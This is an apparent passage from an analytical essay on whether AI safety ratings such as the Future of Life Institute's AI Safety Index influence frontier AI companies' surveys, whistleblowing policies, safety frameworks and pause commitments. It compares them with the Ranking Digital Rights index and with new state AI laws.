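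To test whether ratings change what companies do, we would need to know what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem about the White House commitments, because public information does not show whether companies acted differently after signing because they had signed. Rising grades are weak evidence because the grading has changed too. Google DeepMind and Meta both scored higher in July 2026 than in December 2024, but by then the Future of Life Institute had dropped indicators such as carbon offsets and replaced three of its seven panellists. Checking whether companies did what raters asked them to do is more informative.

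### Who answers the survey

The institute has sent companies a survey for every edition of the AI Safety Index. These are the responses of the six companies that it has graded from the start:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Only pointed to public documents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Only pointed to public documents | No | No | Yes |
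| Anthropic | Only pointed to public documents | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the companies that joined the index later (DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) has answered.

The first survey had 85 questions, and the Future of Life Institute lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if the company did not engage with it. A step is usually 0.3 or 0.4 points in one of six domains, so the penalty lowered the overall score by only about 0.05 to 0.07 points. Later surveys were less than half as long, which may have helped persuade OpenAI to respond. But the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded no response from Google DeepMind or Meta in July 2025.

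Google DeepMind's change of mind about answering the survey is some of the best evidence that the index affects companies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute announced that Google DeepMind had fallen behind OpenAI. Hardin attributed this partly to OpenAI's survey answers and published whistleblower policy. When the next survey came three months later, Google DeepMind answered it and shared details of its own whistleblower policy. In December, the institute advised Meta to complete the survey too, and Meta did so the following spring.

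The index is a better explanation for these answers than any law, because the survey exists only for the index. Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that participation showed that companies cared. He has an interest in the index's success, and Axios reported no decision that the index had changed.

The institute has also made participation sound newer than it was. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time", but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new. The number stayed at five in 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out. xAI had answered three times without ever getting an overall grade above a D, so it may have decided that answering was not worth the effort.

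Answering a survey is also a small change. A company can skip questions, and it can describe its existing practices without improving them.

### Whether companies followed the advice

The institute publishes recommendations for each company, so later editions offer a rough check on whether Google DeepMind and Meta followed them:

| Company | Recommendation | First made | Situation in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
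| Google DeepMind | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | July 2025 | Not published |
| Google DeepMind | Coordinate its safety team with Google's policy team | July 2025 | Reviewers still saw a gap between its chief executive's statements and Google's political conduct |
| Google DeepMind | Make its risk thresholds measurable | December 2025 | The institute repeated the advice |
| Meta | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | July 2025 | Not published, though it described the policy in the survey |
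| Meta | Do more risk assessment and publish it | July 2025 | Reviewers credited it with more internal and external testing |
| Meta | Clarify who makes safety decisions | December 2025 | Its new framework names two executives |
| Meta | Be more cautious about releasing model weights | December 2025 | It launched Muse Spark without open weights |

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their whistleblowing policies. This is the most useful test of the ratings' influence because four companies received the same advice. A year later, only Anthropic had published its policy. The institute's index may have influenced Anthropic, which had told the institute in the meantime that it would release a public version soon. Another possible reason is California's new whistleblower protections, which took effect in January 2026.

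OpenAI published its policy before any of them did, but only after journalists revealed that it contained highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Press coverage therefore explains the decision to publish better than the index does, even though OpenAI then received credit for it in the index.

Meta followed more of the advice than Google DeepMind did, but it was also changing for other reasons. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a change of leadership. Meta also replaced its framework three months after California's law began to require one. The new leadership and the law together explain Meta's extra testing and clearer lines of authority at least as well as the index does. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark's weights private probably had more to do with business, since it prevents competitors from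 downloading and copying the model.

SaferAI's ratings may have had some effect on Microsoft. SaferAI had criticized Microsoft's framework for omitting manipulation and loss of control, and Microsoft later added both risks. However, the revision came exactly a year after the first version and a month after California's law took effect, so Microsoft might have made it anyway. Amazon's current framework still omits both risks, although SaferAI had made the same criticism of Amazon.

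The ratings do little to explain why the companies have frameworks. Google DeepMind published its first framework almost seven months before the first AI Safety Index. The deadline set in Seoul explains the other three much better, since Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all met it but the index graded only Meta. The institute itself links the 2026 updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. In July 2025 the institute told DeepSeek to publish a framework, and a year later DeepSeek still had none.

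The evidence that a rating changed what companies disclose is stronger for the transparency index. In response to it, some companies published for the first time how they protect model weights, but Meta later became much less open.

### The retreat from promises to pause

Companies weakened their promises to pause, contrary to what the raters wanted. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backed away from its own. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI had kept the option to adjust its safety requirements if competitors behaved differently.

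Competition is the most likely cause, because several of the new conditions mention competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute notes that these proposals depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms everyone can verify. A better grade would do little to make up for the customers and researchers a company could lose to its rivals by pausing alone.

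The risk of a fine for breaking a framework may also have contributed. But the fines are small for companies of this size, and a legal motive alone would not explain why the new conditions depend on competitors.

The panel did not consistently lower companies' grades for weakening their promises to pause. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the Safety Frameworks grades of Anthropic and Meta rose, OpenAI's stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's fell. Improvements elsewhere in a framework can outweigh a weaker promise, so a company that looked only at its grade might not have noticed that reviewers objected to the change.

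### Evidence from an older index

Researchers have more systematically studied the influence of an older index, Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on what they disclose about privacy and freedom of expression. *From Statistics to Stories* (Kogen, 2024) draws on a 2018 evaluation that the US State Department required as one of the index's funders. Kogen read the project's internal documents and interviewed people from 14 civil society organisations. The evaluation also included interviews with people from 12 companies.

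The index then covered 22 companies, and 15 of them had discussed their preliminary results with the project. Eight of the 12 company interviewees said they had changed their disclosures in line with the index's criteria. One interviewee worked for a company not in the index, so at least seven of the 22 ranked companies, or about a third, reported such a change.

This is better evidence of influence than anything the AI raters have offered, but companies that agreed to an interview probably cared more about the index than those that did not. They were also describing changes to their disclosures, which a company can change without changing how it treats users' data. Kogen concluded that the index had at least a limited effect on companies, but that the extent was unclear.

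Kogen mainly examined whether an index could help campaigners, and found that it could, with some reservations. Scores based on a transparent method gave campaigners credible evidence to take to companies, journalists and policymakers. Different groups could also use the same data for different causes, such as children's rights or privacy.

Seven of the 14 organisations knew the index and thought it highly relevant, but had used it only superficially. Each edition contained more than 10,000 data points, and campaigners wanted the project to pick out the most newsworthy findings for them. Kogen thought campaigners were better placed to do this themselves, and suggested in Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (2022) that they could compare companies on a single indicator that mattered to them.

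A small campaign group could find SaferAI's 780 marks daunting. The AI Safety Index's letter grades are much easier to put in a headline, but they give campaigners less detail to use when arguing with a company.

Early improvements in disclosure may not last. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025), which assessed the largest technology platforms for the first time in three years, found that they were stagnating on human rights and that some were becoming less transparent.

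Investors have used the older index to pressure all four companies. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) listed Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among 21 companies with which it coordinated discussions using the index's data. Ranking Digital Rights also supported shareholder proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

There is much less evidence that the AI safety ratings have had an effect. The Future of Life Institute refers to policymakers, researchers and practitioners who "rely on the Index", but it does not name a regulator, investor or buyer that does, or describe a decision that a grade affected. The clearest connection with regulation is that the new laws inform the ratings, since the institute now gives its reviewers summaries of them.

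### What the law adds

A company can ignore a rater's advice, but several governments now require some of the same practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026).

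Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show how they comply with binding obligations under the EU's AI Act. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that companies fell short of standards like the code on independent oversight, threat modelling, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. SaferAI marks companies down for the same weaknesses. If European regulators enforce the obligations strictly, companies will have a stronger reason to fix these weaknesses than a low score gives them.

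These laws could fill several gaps in the ratings. The AI Safety Index leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, but both are far above New York's revenue threshold, so the law should apply to them as long as their models count as frontier models. Once every large developer has to publish a framework, raters will learn little from checking whether one exists. They could spend more time assessing how good it is and whether the company follows it.

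Incident reports could help researchers test whether better grades predict fewer failures. A legal duty to report would make companies' records easier to compare if companies obeyed it and the states published enough detail.

The Illinois audits could fill the largest gap, the lack of independent review. Their value to raters will depend on what the auditors examine and how much they publish. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve a company whose framework sets thresholds far too high. The institute's panel similarly warned that the new laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously and companies do not treat them as box-ticking exercises.
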